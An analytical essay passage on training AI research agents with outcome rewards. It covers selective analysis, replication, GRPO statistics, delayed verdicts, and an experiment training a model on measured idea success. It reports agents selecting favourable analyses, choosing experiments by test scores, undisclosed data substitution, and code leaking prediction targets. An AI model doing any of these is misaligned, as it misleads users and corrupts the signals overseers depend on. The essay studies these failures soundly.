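So far the bad ideas have succeeded 5% of the time, whatever the agent does. But an agent could run several analyses of each idea and report the best result. If each analysis of a bad idea has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the analyses are independent, seven analyses give a 30% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁷). Analyses of the same data are usually correlated, so reaching 30% might take more than seven, but extra analyses take an agent very little effort.

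If bad ideas succeed 30% of the time, the 900 bad ideas produce 270 positive results instead of 45, while the 100 good ideas still produce 80. The share of positive results that come from good ideas then drops from 64% to about 23% (80 of 350). Trying again will also help some good ideas succeed, but even if all 100 did, the share would be only 27%.

Meanwhile the agent's overall success rate rises from 12.5% to 35%. To reach 35% honestly, it would need 40% of its ideas to be good, four times as many as before. Most agents would surely find it easier to learn to run seven analyses, and the outcome reward is the same either way.

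Luck that the agent cannot influence is less harmful. A lucky seed is as likely to help a careful attempt as a careless one, so the luck cancels out over many episodes. This noise slows learning but doesn't push the agent in any particular direction. The noise does not cancel out when the agent's own habits affect the luck. For example, attempts that include extra analyses succeed more often, so GRPO makes extra analyses more common, and further episodes strengthen the habit. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as some attempts include extra analyses by accident.

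The habit may not look dishonest, as with the single runs in the document-order example. On AIME'24, an agent that runs each version once will see a 5-point gain from a useless change about 23 times as often as one that runs each version ten times.

This also means a developer can't measure the quality of an outcome reward once and rely on the answer throughout training. With the same reward, the 64% might apply to an agent at the start of training and the 23% to the same agent later.

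Agents already select results when asked for striking ones. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, whereas a sound test would give one 5% of the time. With a false positive rate of 54%, only 14% of the positive results in the thousand-idea example would come from good ideas.

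The request invited this behaviour, but not every model showed it. Given data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same analysis regardless. In another test, on data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.4 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result was significant. So asking an agent to be careful, or trusting its report that it was, is not enough.

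People who use agents at work can apply the same pressure. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes employees who wanted their website tests to succeed. One asked whether there was any seven-day period in which the new version had a significant effect. In several sessions, the agent recommended tricks such as removing data from unfavourable days.

### Choosing experiments by their test scores

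The standard way to guard against this kind of selection in machine learning is to split the data three ways. Researchers train the model on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and leave the test data alone until a final measurement. If they choose between versions by test score, the winner wins partly by luck, and its score is too high.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow this rule. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems could not have seen it in training. From each of 20 projects they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training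 and validation scores had the best test score. Each system chose which candidate to take forward 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

| System | Candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |
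| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

A researcher should suspect a mistake when a model does badly in training but very well on the test. The AI Scientist v2 picked such a model about half the time. Agent Laboratory picked one much less often, but test scores clearly influenced its choices too.

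Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported only the more flattering measure. But both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up a new dataset, without saying so in the papers they wrote. In a few runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on data where deliberately wrong labels should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%.

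These are 2025 systems, and nobody had trained them to seek high test scores. The preference came from the component that compares experiments and picks a winner. Newer agents may behave better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found no significant reward hacking in two case studies. But an outcome reward based on test scores would train the same preference into the agent itself.

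The problem is hard to catch by reading only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model check projects for four kinds of flaw, including this one, when half the projects contained the flaw. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

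### Cleaning the signal

Defenders of outcome rewards can reasonably reply that a developer could reward only results that survive a second test, which the agent doesn't control. In the thousand-idea example, suppose an independent team repeats every positive result, again with an 80% chance of a positive result if the idea is good and a 5% chance if it isn't. Of the honest agent's 80 true positives, 64 survive, along with about 2 of its 45 false positives. True positives then make up 97% of the rewarded results, up from 64%.

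Replication also works fairly well against an agent that selects its results. About 14 of its 270 false positives survive, so good ideas make up 83% of the rewarded results. Selection now raises the agent's total reward by only about 17%, whereas without replication it nearly tripled the reward. But the replication has to be independent. If a copy of the same agent does it, with the same bad habits and a 30% success rate for bad ideas, good ideas make up only 44% of the rewarded results.

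The second test has drawbacks even when it works. It misses another 16 good ideas, so 36 of the original 100 now get no reward. If the agent selects its results, the developer also has to pay for 350 replications instead of 125. Careful tests of bad ideas also still get no reward.

How hard it is to replicate a result or get fresh test data depends mostly on the field. For a small machine-learning experiment, replication means running the code again with new seeds. That might multiply the computing bill by ten and turn an hour's wait into a day's, which many developers could manage. Fresh test data are easy to get when a program can generate them, as with the coloured shapes, but harder when people have to write them. A competition like AIME produces only a few dozen new problems a year. Test data also stop being fresh once a developer has used them to reward many episodes, because the agent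 can adapt to their quirks.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a check that needs no new data. They rerun the agent on many random portions of the original data and record when it chooses the same analysis. If it does so twice as often when the result looks at least as good as the original, they double the reported p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance. A p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is not significant by the usual standard. In simulations, this brought the rate of false positives back to near 5%. However, the check requires many extra runs and works poorly for open-ended tasks in which the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice.

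Studies of people cost far more to repeat. *Never Cross a River Four Feet Deep on Average* describes Putilin's attempt to replicate a 2023 study that claimed flashing lights in time with a person's brain waves speeds up learning. The replication cost $32,000 and found no such effect. Putilin concluded that a careful look at the original data would have revealed the problem.

Even checking existing data takes a lot of work. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that spent two years trying to reproduce the results of 64 articles from the original authors' materials. They could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data.

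SCORE took even longer. It began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers, according to The New York Times (2026), and its main replication results appeared in 2026. The teams started replications of 198 papers and finished 164, whereas an agent in training may go through 164 episodes in minutes.

A developer could save money by replicating a random tenth of the positive results and giving each confirmed one ten times the reward. The average reward for any habit would stay the same, so selection would still bring little reward. But the agent would receive its rewards a tenth as often, which would make them noisier and leave it with fewer successes to learn from.

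## What do rare, late and noisy rewards do to learning?

Replicating only a tenth of an agent's results keeps the reward trustworthy but makes it rarer. How much less the agent learns as a result depends on how the training algorithm uses each reward.

### From a reward to a change in the model

Policy gradient methods update a model with this rule:

θ ← θ + η × (1/*G*) × Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*), for *i* = 1 to *G*

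θ stands for all the model's parameters, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces their old values. The model makes *G* attempts, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, at the task *x*. π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters, would write attempt *i* exactly as it did. ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the direction of parameter change that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

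*A*ᵢ is the advantage of attempt *i*. A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. GRPO calculates the advantage from the rewards in the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and mean(*r*) and sd(*r*) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Practical implementations also limit how much one update can change the model.

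Suppose an agent trained with GRPO attempts a research task 16 times and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 8 attempts succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. For *m* successes in *K* attempts, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the advantage as √((*K* − *m*)/*m*) for a success and −√(*m*/(*K* − *m*)) for a failure. The advantages in a group always add up to zero (*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026), so GRPO can't encourage one attempt without discouraging others.

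A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The log probability of an attempt is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage multiplies all of them. In a project of a million tokens, the tokens that state the hypothesis get the same weight as those that name a temporary file. The algorithm depends on many attempts to separate the two, because good hypotheses should turn up more often among the successes than among the failures, while file names should turn up about equally often in both.

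### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model doesn't change. The same happens if all 16 succeed. When attempts succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, given in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026), is

1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

At a 50% success rate, nearly every group of 16 projects includes both successes and failures. The share of such mixed groups falls to 69% at a 7% success rate, roughly Citeline's rate for new drugs, then to 15% at 1% and under 2% at 0.1%. At the 1% rate, a developer would pay for 16 complete projects and get no training signal from them about six times out of seven.

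Larger groups help, but when success is rare they may need to include hundreds of attempts per task. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a task with a 1% success rate needs 100 attempts on average before GRPO gets a learning signal, and 229 attempts for a 90% chance of one. Running 200 attempts is feasible for a school mathematics problem but may not be for a research project.

Another answer is to choose tasks of the right difficulty. According to *DRIFT* (2026), at least 83% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures if the success rate is between 20% and 80%. Some research is in that range. In psychology registered reports, for example, the data supported the hypothesis 44% of the time. But a developer who kept to that range would leave out many of the questions people most want answered, because their chance of success is often too low.

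*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that, in real training runs on reasoning problems, a model's relative performance was worse when the share of problems on which every attempt failed was larger, with a correlation of −0.86. Part of this correlation must be circular, because a weaker model fails more problems to begin with.

A group with a single success changes the model, but not very reliably. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows why. The accidental features of eight successes differ and mostly cancel out, but a single success leaves nothing to average, so the update encourages everything about that attempt, from the hypothesis to the file names. In research, the success may also be false. If one idea in a hundred is good and the test has the error rates used earlier, only 14% of positive results come from good ideas, so the one attempt with an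 advantage of +3.87 is probably a false positive.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success extra weight, but this does not make up for all the groups without one. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* proves that when the success rate is low, the average signal about correctness shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

A developer could avoid all-or-nothing rewards by basing the reward on the size of the improvement, as in the document-order example, where the reward was the drop in error. The rewards in a group would then almost never be equal. But if all 16 ideas are useless, the differences between their rewards are pure luck, and GRPO divides those differences by their spread. Whether the spread is 0.01 or 1, the luckiest idea will typically have an advantage of about +1.8, so the gradient is random instead of zero. Random updates cancel out in the long run, unless the agent's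 habits affect the luck, as relying on single runs does.

### How much information is in a verdict?

Information theory offers another way to measure the problem. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, then learning whether it succeeded provides on average at most

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

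When failure is nearly certain, hearing of another failure is no surprise and adds little.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures | Most information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 81% | 0.47 bits |
| 5% | 56% | 0.29 bits |
| 1% | 15% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01 bits |

Patel used this formula in an essay comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In the essay's example, an untrained model has to complete "The sky is". In pretraining, it is given the right answer, "blue", and the update immediately makes that word more probable. With a pass/fail reward, it would guess "halcyon", learn only that this was wrong, guess "serendipity", and continue for something like 100,000 guesses. Patel adds that each tenfold rise in the success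 rate takes about as much computing power as the previous one. A model improving from one success in 100,000 to one in two would therefore use most of that computing power at success rates where a pass/fail result carries almost no information.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information models gain per unit of computing in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Picking one token out of the 50,000 to 100,000 that a model can use takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already partly predict the next token, so Ord puts the information gained at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 wrote over 10,000 tokens for each reward and received at most one bit from it. For tasks that take a person about an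 hour and a half, Ord guesses that an agent writes a million tokens per attempt. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per unit of computing by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and that the factor will grow as tasks get longer. He also cites Steve Newman's point that an agent trained on month-long projects would learn very slowly, since it would get only one bit from each month of work.

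Research would often provide less information than this, because Ord assumes a success rate of 50%, where a verdict is most informative. At a success rate of 1%, a million tokens would yield 0.08 bits.

Ord cautions that the numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value, since it nearly always matters whether an attempt succeeded, while much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth very little. Because reinforcement learning has plainly worked, Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills in depth and that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what it teaches.

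*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post by someone who at first agreed with Ord, develops the point about value into a fuller reply. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to nearly always completing it in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and strong gains can appear within ten. The post argues that most of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to whether it will succeed at a given task, whereas a pass/fail reward carries information only about success. A few bits of that information can be enough for a model that already has nearly all the knowledge it needs.

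The argument is speculative, as the post says, but it fits the record better than the raw ratio does. It requires that the model already succeed fairly often before reinforcement learning begins, since otherwise hardly any attempt earns a reward. It also requires that the reward measure what the developer wants, which the post assumes in a footnote.

In research the second condition often fails, and the resulting loss of information can be calculated. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, 12.5% of the tests came out positive, so each verdict carried 0.54 bits of information. Only 0.21 of those bits were about whether the idea was good, and the rest reflected luck in the test. When the agent ran seven analyses of each idea, its success rate rose to 35% and each verdict carried 0.93 bits, close to the maximum of 1, but only 0.07 bits were about whether the idea was good. A developer who saw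 the success rate rise towards 50% might think the training signal was improving, even though it had lost two thirds of its information about which ideas were good.

### How many projects does it take to learn one habit?

Suppose a research agent succeeds in 5% of its projects, and that a certain habit, such as searching for earlier failures before choosing an idea, would raise this to 6%. A statistician looking for the difference would normally want an 80% chance of finding it, and would accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of projects needed with the habit, and again without it, is about

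*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 comes from the statistician's two error rates. With 5% and 6%, *n* is about 8,200, or 16,400 projects altogether.

If each project takes a million tokens, as Ord guesses, learning this one habit would take 16 billion tokens. Ord puts GPT-4's pretraining at about 10 trillion tokens, so a large company could easily afford this. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $164,000, but that covers only the agent's own writing. If each project also needed $1,000 of computing for its experiments, the total would be about $16 million. If each project's experiments cost $32,000, as Putilin's replication of the flashing-lights study did, the total would be about $525 million.

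Comparing training to a statistical test is too pessimistic, however, for two reasons. The same projects provide evidence about many habits at once, as long as the habits vary from project to project. A policy gradient also doesn't require statistical significance. It changes the model a little after each group, and if good habits earn even slightly more than bad ones, the average change is in the right direction. 16,400 is the number of projects at which a small advantage starts to stand out from luck. Larger effects stand out much sooner, and a habit that raised the success rate from 50% to 60% would need fewer than 400 projects on each side.

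False positives make small effects harder to detect. Suppose the 5% and 6% are instead the shares of the agent's ideas that are good, and the agent gets the reward whenever a test comes out positive. With the same error rates as before, the habit raises the reward rate only from 8.75% to 9.5%. Detecting that difference takes about 23,000 projects on each side, nearly three times as many.

By comparison, running seven analyses and reporting the best raises the rate of reward from 8.75% to 32.5% in the same setting. About 40 projects with this practice and 40 without it are enough to detect the increase.

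| What earns the reward | Projects per side to detect slightly better ideas | Projects per side to detect selective analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A positive first test | 23,000 | 40 |
| A positive first test and an independent replication | 14,000 | 4,300 |

With an unreplicated outcome reward, it therefore takes hundreds of times more evidence to learn that slightly better ideas raise the reward than to learn that selective analysis does. Replication makes the benefit of better ideas somewhat easier to learn and the benefit of selective analysis about 100 times harder. Selective analysis still takes less evidence to learn, because a few false positives pass both the original test and the replication.

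### Can an algorithm work out which steps mattered?

All these figures are based on one verdict per project. A developer could instead reward each step separately, which researchers call process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision. (Who or what could judge the steps of a research project is a separate problem.) In an influential early comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained models to pick the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem. Models trained on verdicts on each step picked better than models trained on verdicts on the whole solution, however much training data they had.

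However, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from total rewards is not fundamentally harder than learning from rewards for each step. It may require more episodes, but only by a factor that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of steps.

Jia and colleagues fit a value to every step so that the values add up to the observed total rewards, then train on those values as if someone had supplied them. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list the items but give only the totals. With enough receipts, and enough different combinations of items, only one set of prices fits them all. Errors in the fitted values could still cancel, with one step rated too high and a later one too low. The proof shows that such errors can't be large at any situation that comes up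 often, because many different beginnings and endings meet there. If the beginnings were badly misjudged, the totals would vary in ways the fitted values couldn't match.

Their bound on the error is proportional to

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *N*)

*H* is the number of steps, *N* is the number of recorded episodes, |*R*| is the number of candidate ways of valuing the steps, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage, as the largest ratio of how often the new agent would take some action in some situation to how often that happens in the recorded data. If the new agent does something that never appears in the data, *C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

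The theorem also requires that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step, that the true way of valuing steps is among the candidates, and that different episodes pass through the same situations. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition is difficult to meet with language models. When each token counts as an action, the situation is the entire text so far, so two episodes that differ in one early word never share a situation after that word. The data must then cover whole episodes rather than individual steps, which can require exponentially more data.

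Research projects fit the other assumptions poorly too. The value of a control experiment depends on which hypothesis it tests, so a project's value is hardly the sum of separate values for each step. A single fatal flaw can also make all the other steps worthless.

Even where the theorem applies, a power of *H* can be a large number. A tenfold increase in steps may require 1,000 times as many episodes to keep the same error bound. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the number needed in practice may be much lower. In a setting where the learner has to find the one step that went wrong, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples than outcome supervision for a chain of 20 steps, and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps. According to the paper, such ratios are compatible with the theorem. A factor of 20 is manageable when episodes are cheap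 to run, but it would make outcome supervision impractical for clinical trials.

The theorem covers data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data as they learn, which is closer to how developers train research agents. It presents an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone when the range of situations an agent can reach is limited enough. But it also describes a two-step problem in which, as the number of features that determine the reward grows, learning from outcomes takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step-by-step rewards. The length of a task therefore doesn't determine by itself whether outcome rewards are practical. Nobody has shown whether research is more like the problems the algorithm can handle or more like the two-step problem.

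### Building long tasks out of short ones

A developer may be able to raise a model's success rate before giving it long tasks. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) did this with school mathematics by joining simple word problems into chains, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In one example, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. They rewarded the model only if its final answer was right.

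If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, it completes a five-step chain 33% of the time, a 20-step chain about 1% of the time and a 50-step chain about once in 70,000 attempts. Real models do worse. The small model in the experiment solved 83% of single problems, so it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains if the steps were independent, but it solved only 35%. Keeping track of intermediate results seems to be a separate skill.

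Motwani and colleagues trained the model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared this curriculum with other ways of using the same amount of computing power.

| Training | Chains of two solved | Chains of five solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 35.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 37.1% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 43.4% | 1.5% |
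| All lengths in random order | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| One to five in order | 58.5% | 9.8% |

The curriculum nearly tripled the success rate on chains of five, while training directly on those chains lowered it. Some of the skill carried over to problems not built as chains. The curriculum raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems.

Motwani and colleagues also explain the gain mathematically. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. If success becomes exponentially rarer with each extra step, direct training needs exponentially more attempts per update. With a curriculum, the agent has nearly mastered the earlier steps before it meets a new one, so the number of attempts needs to grow only in proportion to the length of the chain. The proof makes the simplifying assumptions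 that each skill has its own parameters and that the agent doesn't forget what it has learned, but the experimental results are consistent with it.

A research agent could learn this way to write code, debug it, run a fair comparison and keep track of hundreds of results. Projects fail without these skills. But a research project also fails if its idea is false, even when every step is executed perfectly, whereas a chain of correct arithmetic steps always gives the right answer. Once the agent executes its projects without mistakes, its success rate equals the share of its ideas that are good, and more practice at execution won't raise it. Training on easy research questions before hard ones might also improve the agent's ideas, if the judgement it learns on the easy questions carries over.

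### Why longer tasks have not slowed AI progress

AI progress stayed fast as developers moved to longer tasks, although the unfavourable arithmetic implies that it should have slowed. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), Patel offered prizes for explaining why it had not. He recalled an earlier expectation that agents would have to work for days before anyone could tell whether they had done the work correctly, so developers would get less and less reward signal per unit of computing power. He also recalled that companies had increased the computing power for reinforcement learning many times over between GPT-4 and o3 and could not immediately do so again.

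In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the software engineer Goedecke suspects that companies have learned to use the same computing power far more efficiently, often by fixing silly mistakes. He cites a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the job. Fixing a few such bugs could outweigh a large theoretical inefficiency in longer-horizon training. He also doubts that people can measure progress well once models are about as clever as people, so a slowdown might have gone unnoticed.

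Goedecke's third explanation, which bears most on research agents, is that much of an agent's capability comes from things other than raw intelligence, such as working memory, familiarity with tools, or persistence. He points to a well-known test in which models failed long versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models could write a program to solve it, but they didn't start once they had determined that it would take hundreds of moves. His "pet theory" is that training on longer tasks taught models not to give up. If so, an agent could learn persistence from tasks that take hours and apply it to projects that take months, without being rewarded for any project of that length.

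*Why is AI still scaling?*, another response to the same question, attributes the progress mostly to better pretraining. It argues that pretraining raises the limit of what a model can do and reinforcement learning helps the model reach it. Models trained on checkable problems may also learn to judge their own unfinished work. An agent that notices halfway through that a proof has gone wrong doesn't have to wait for the reward at the end. Patel gives a human example of learning without relying on the final outcome: an entrepreneur starting a second company has learned a great deal from the first, but very little of it from whether that company succeeded.

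None of these explanations has much direct evidence, and several may be true at once. The fast progress supports critics of results-blind reward less than it might seem to. If better pretraining, bug fixes and persistence are responsible, the progress doesn't show that rewards at the end of long projects teach agents much. Also, a "long" task in this debate usually means hours or days of work, followed by a check that a program can run in minutes. Progress on such tasks is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning breaks down as tasks get longer, but it is almost no evidence about learning from verdicts that arrive years later.

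### Waiting for the verdict

Late rewards limit how often a model can be updated. A developer with enough money could run 10,000 projects in parallel, which would make up for the rarity of rewards and average out much of the noise. But if each project takes a year to judge, the model can be updated only once in that time. The next 10,000 projects, run with the updated model, take another year.

The table shows how long training would take if the developer waited for each batch before starting the next. Ten updates is about the fewest that produce strong gains, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, and 200 is the number in one stage of *h1*'s curriculum.

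| Time to a verdict | Ten updates | 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 8 days |
| 3 days | 1 month | 20 months |
| 1 year | 10 years | 200 years |
| 10 years | 100 years | 2,000 years |

A developer could stagger the projects, starting a new batch every month. After the first year, verdicts would arrive monthly. But each verdict would be about projects the model carried out a year earlier, and the model may have been updated up to a dozen times since. The policy gradient rule assumes that the attempts came from the current model. An update that discourages a mistake the model no longer makes is wasted, or does harm by changing parameters that now serve another purpose.

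The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each old attempt's contribution by the probability that the present model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would have. For long texts, this ratio can become extremely large or small. If the present model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the ratio is about 21,000, and if each is 1% lower, it is about 1/23,000. A few old attempts would then dominate the update. Developers can cap the ratio, but this brings back some of the error that the correction was meant to remove.

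Older agents that learned to play Atari video games could train on records of games played by much earlier versions of themselves. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that language models are far more sensitive, and that tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them can make training collapse. It conjectures that this is because pretraining has already tuned the parameters so finely that almost any push in a slightly wrong direction does damage. If even rounding errors matter, a reward for what a model did a year ago is a poor basis for this kind of update. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, and the field would have moved on, so an idea worth rewarding when the agent had it might now be common knowledge.

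Some of the replies to Ord hold up better than others under such delays. A well-aimed bit of information is as valuable after ten years as after ten minutes, but ten successive updates that each wait ten years for a result still take a century. A curriculum can prepare an agent so well that few of its slow projects fail through bad execution, but it doesn't shorten the wait to learn whether the agent's ideas were good.

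The theorem of Jia and colleagues is best suited to late rewards, because it applies to episodes already on record, even if the present model didn't produce them. An agent could in principle learn from centuries of scientific projects with known outcomes instead of waiting for its own. This would require coverage, meaning that the old projects include the kinds of steps the agent would take in the kinds of situations it would face. The records would also have to include the failures, which journals seldom publish.

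Persistence, familiarity with tools and the ability to check one's own work don't depend on late verdicts, so Goedecke's explanation would hold however slow research became. But a developer can teach these skills without rewarding positive results. A results-blind reward could favour an agent that checks its work and finishes what it started, whether or not its idea turns out to be true.

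## What happened when models were trained on the measured success of their ideas?

Small machine-learning experiments avoid most of the problems caused by delayed results, so they are where outcome rewards should be most likely to teach a model to have better ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* by training a language model on the measured success of its own research ideas. The average idea scored higher after training, but the best ideas were no better than before.

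### From an idea to a score

The researchers had found in earlier work that models' ideas often look convincing and then fail in practice, so they wanted the reward to come from real experiments. They built an automated executor, a system that takes an idea in plain English and returns a benchmark score. It gives a language model the idea and the existing code, and asks for ten versions of the code changes needed to test it. If a version doesn't fit the existing code, the model gets up to two chances to repair it. The executor takes the first version that fits, finds available GPUs (the chips that train AI models), runs the experiment and records the result.

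The pretraining task came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters as fast as possible. Contestants train on eight GPUs until the model's loss, its error on unseen text, falls to 3.28. Si and colleagues instead fixed the training time at 25 minutes and set the reward to 1 divided by the loss.

The post-training task was to improve a program that uses GRPO to teach a small model mathematics. The reward was the small model's highest validation accuracy within a fixed training time. On both tasks, an idea whose code failed to run received a reward of 0.

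During development, some ideas changed the code so that the small language model had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues blocked this by revealing tokens one at a time in the final test. They also put the validation code for the mathematics task where the executor couldn't change it.

They then used standard GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to propose ideas. Each update compared 256 ideas on the post-training task or 128 on the pretraining task. Each pretraining idea needed eight GPUs, so running 128 at once took 1,024. With such large groups and finely graded rewards, there was almost no risk that a group would provide no training signal.

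### A higher average without better ideas

Over 40 rounds of training, the average accuracy on the post-training task rose from 0.253 to 0.343. On the pretraining task, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The score of the best idea in each round fluctuated on both tasks, with no clear upward trend. Si and colleagues consider the best idea more important than the average, because one breakthrough is worth more to science than many safe ideas.

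Fewer crashes could explain the whole rise in the average, because failed runs count as 0. The unmodified post-training code scores 0.48, so the model would have scored higher at every stage by changing nothing. If every idea that ran had only matched that 0.48, an increase from 53% to 71% in the share of ideas that ran would have been enough to raise the average from 0.253 to 0.343. On the pretraining task, the share would have had to rise from 63% to 80% to account for the gain.

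The ideas also became simpler and more alike. At the start, 51 of the 128 pretraining ideas proposed one of two simple changes. One was to replace RMSNorm, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network, with the similar LayerNorm. The other was to average the model's parameters over recent stages of training. By the end, 119 of the 128 did.

The model also wrote less and less reasoning before each idea. Early in training, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which the executor was less able to turn into working code.

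The size of the rewards shows why simple ideas won. The unmodified pretraining code reaches a loss of 3.255, which earns 0.307. The best idea from a separate search, described below, reached 3.141, which earns 0.318. That is only 0.011 more, whereas a crash lost 0.307, about 27 times as much. An idea that good would have to run more than 96% of the time to earn as much on average as a harmless change that always runs. On the post-training task, an idea that reached 69.4%, the best result there, would need to run only 69% of the time to match a harmless change, but the best ideas didn't improve on that task either.

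Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task: showing the model ideas from the previous round, rewarding longer output, and penalising ideas that shared many words with earlier ones. The length reward kept the reasoning long, but the total reward no longer rose. The penalty kept the wording varied, but the ideas did not work markedly better than in the main run. They stopped these runs early, so the remedies might have done more with longer training.

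### Searching with the same scores

The executor's scores were more useful in an evolutionary search, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In each round, the model receives a selection of earlier ideas with their scores. It combines ideas that beat the unmodified code and proposes others meant to be completely different. Combinations make up half the new ideas at first and a larger share in later rounds. Si and colleagues ran the search for ten rounds each with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

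| | Post-training accuracy | Pretraining time to reach the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human entry | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human entries came from the public speedrun leaderboard and from a Stanford course that had assigned the post-training task. Claude Sonnet found the winning post-training idea in the second round by replacing GRPO's objective with a simpler policy gradient and tuning the settings. Its score was the highest of about 500 on the same validation problems, so luck probably helped, and its 0.6-point lead over the best student may not reflect a real difference.

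Claude Opus did best on pretraining. It combined several changes to the network with tuned settings and parameter averaging, a useful idea that was one of the two Qwen had settled on. Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while the other two models levelled off early.

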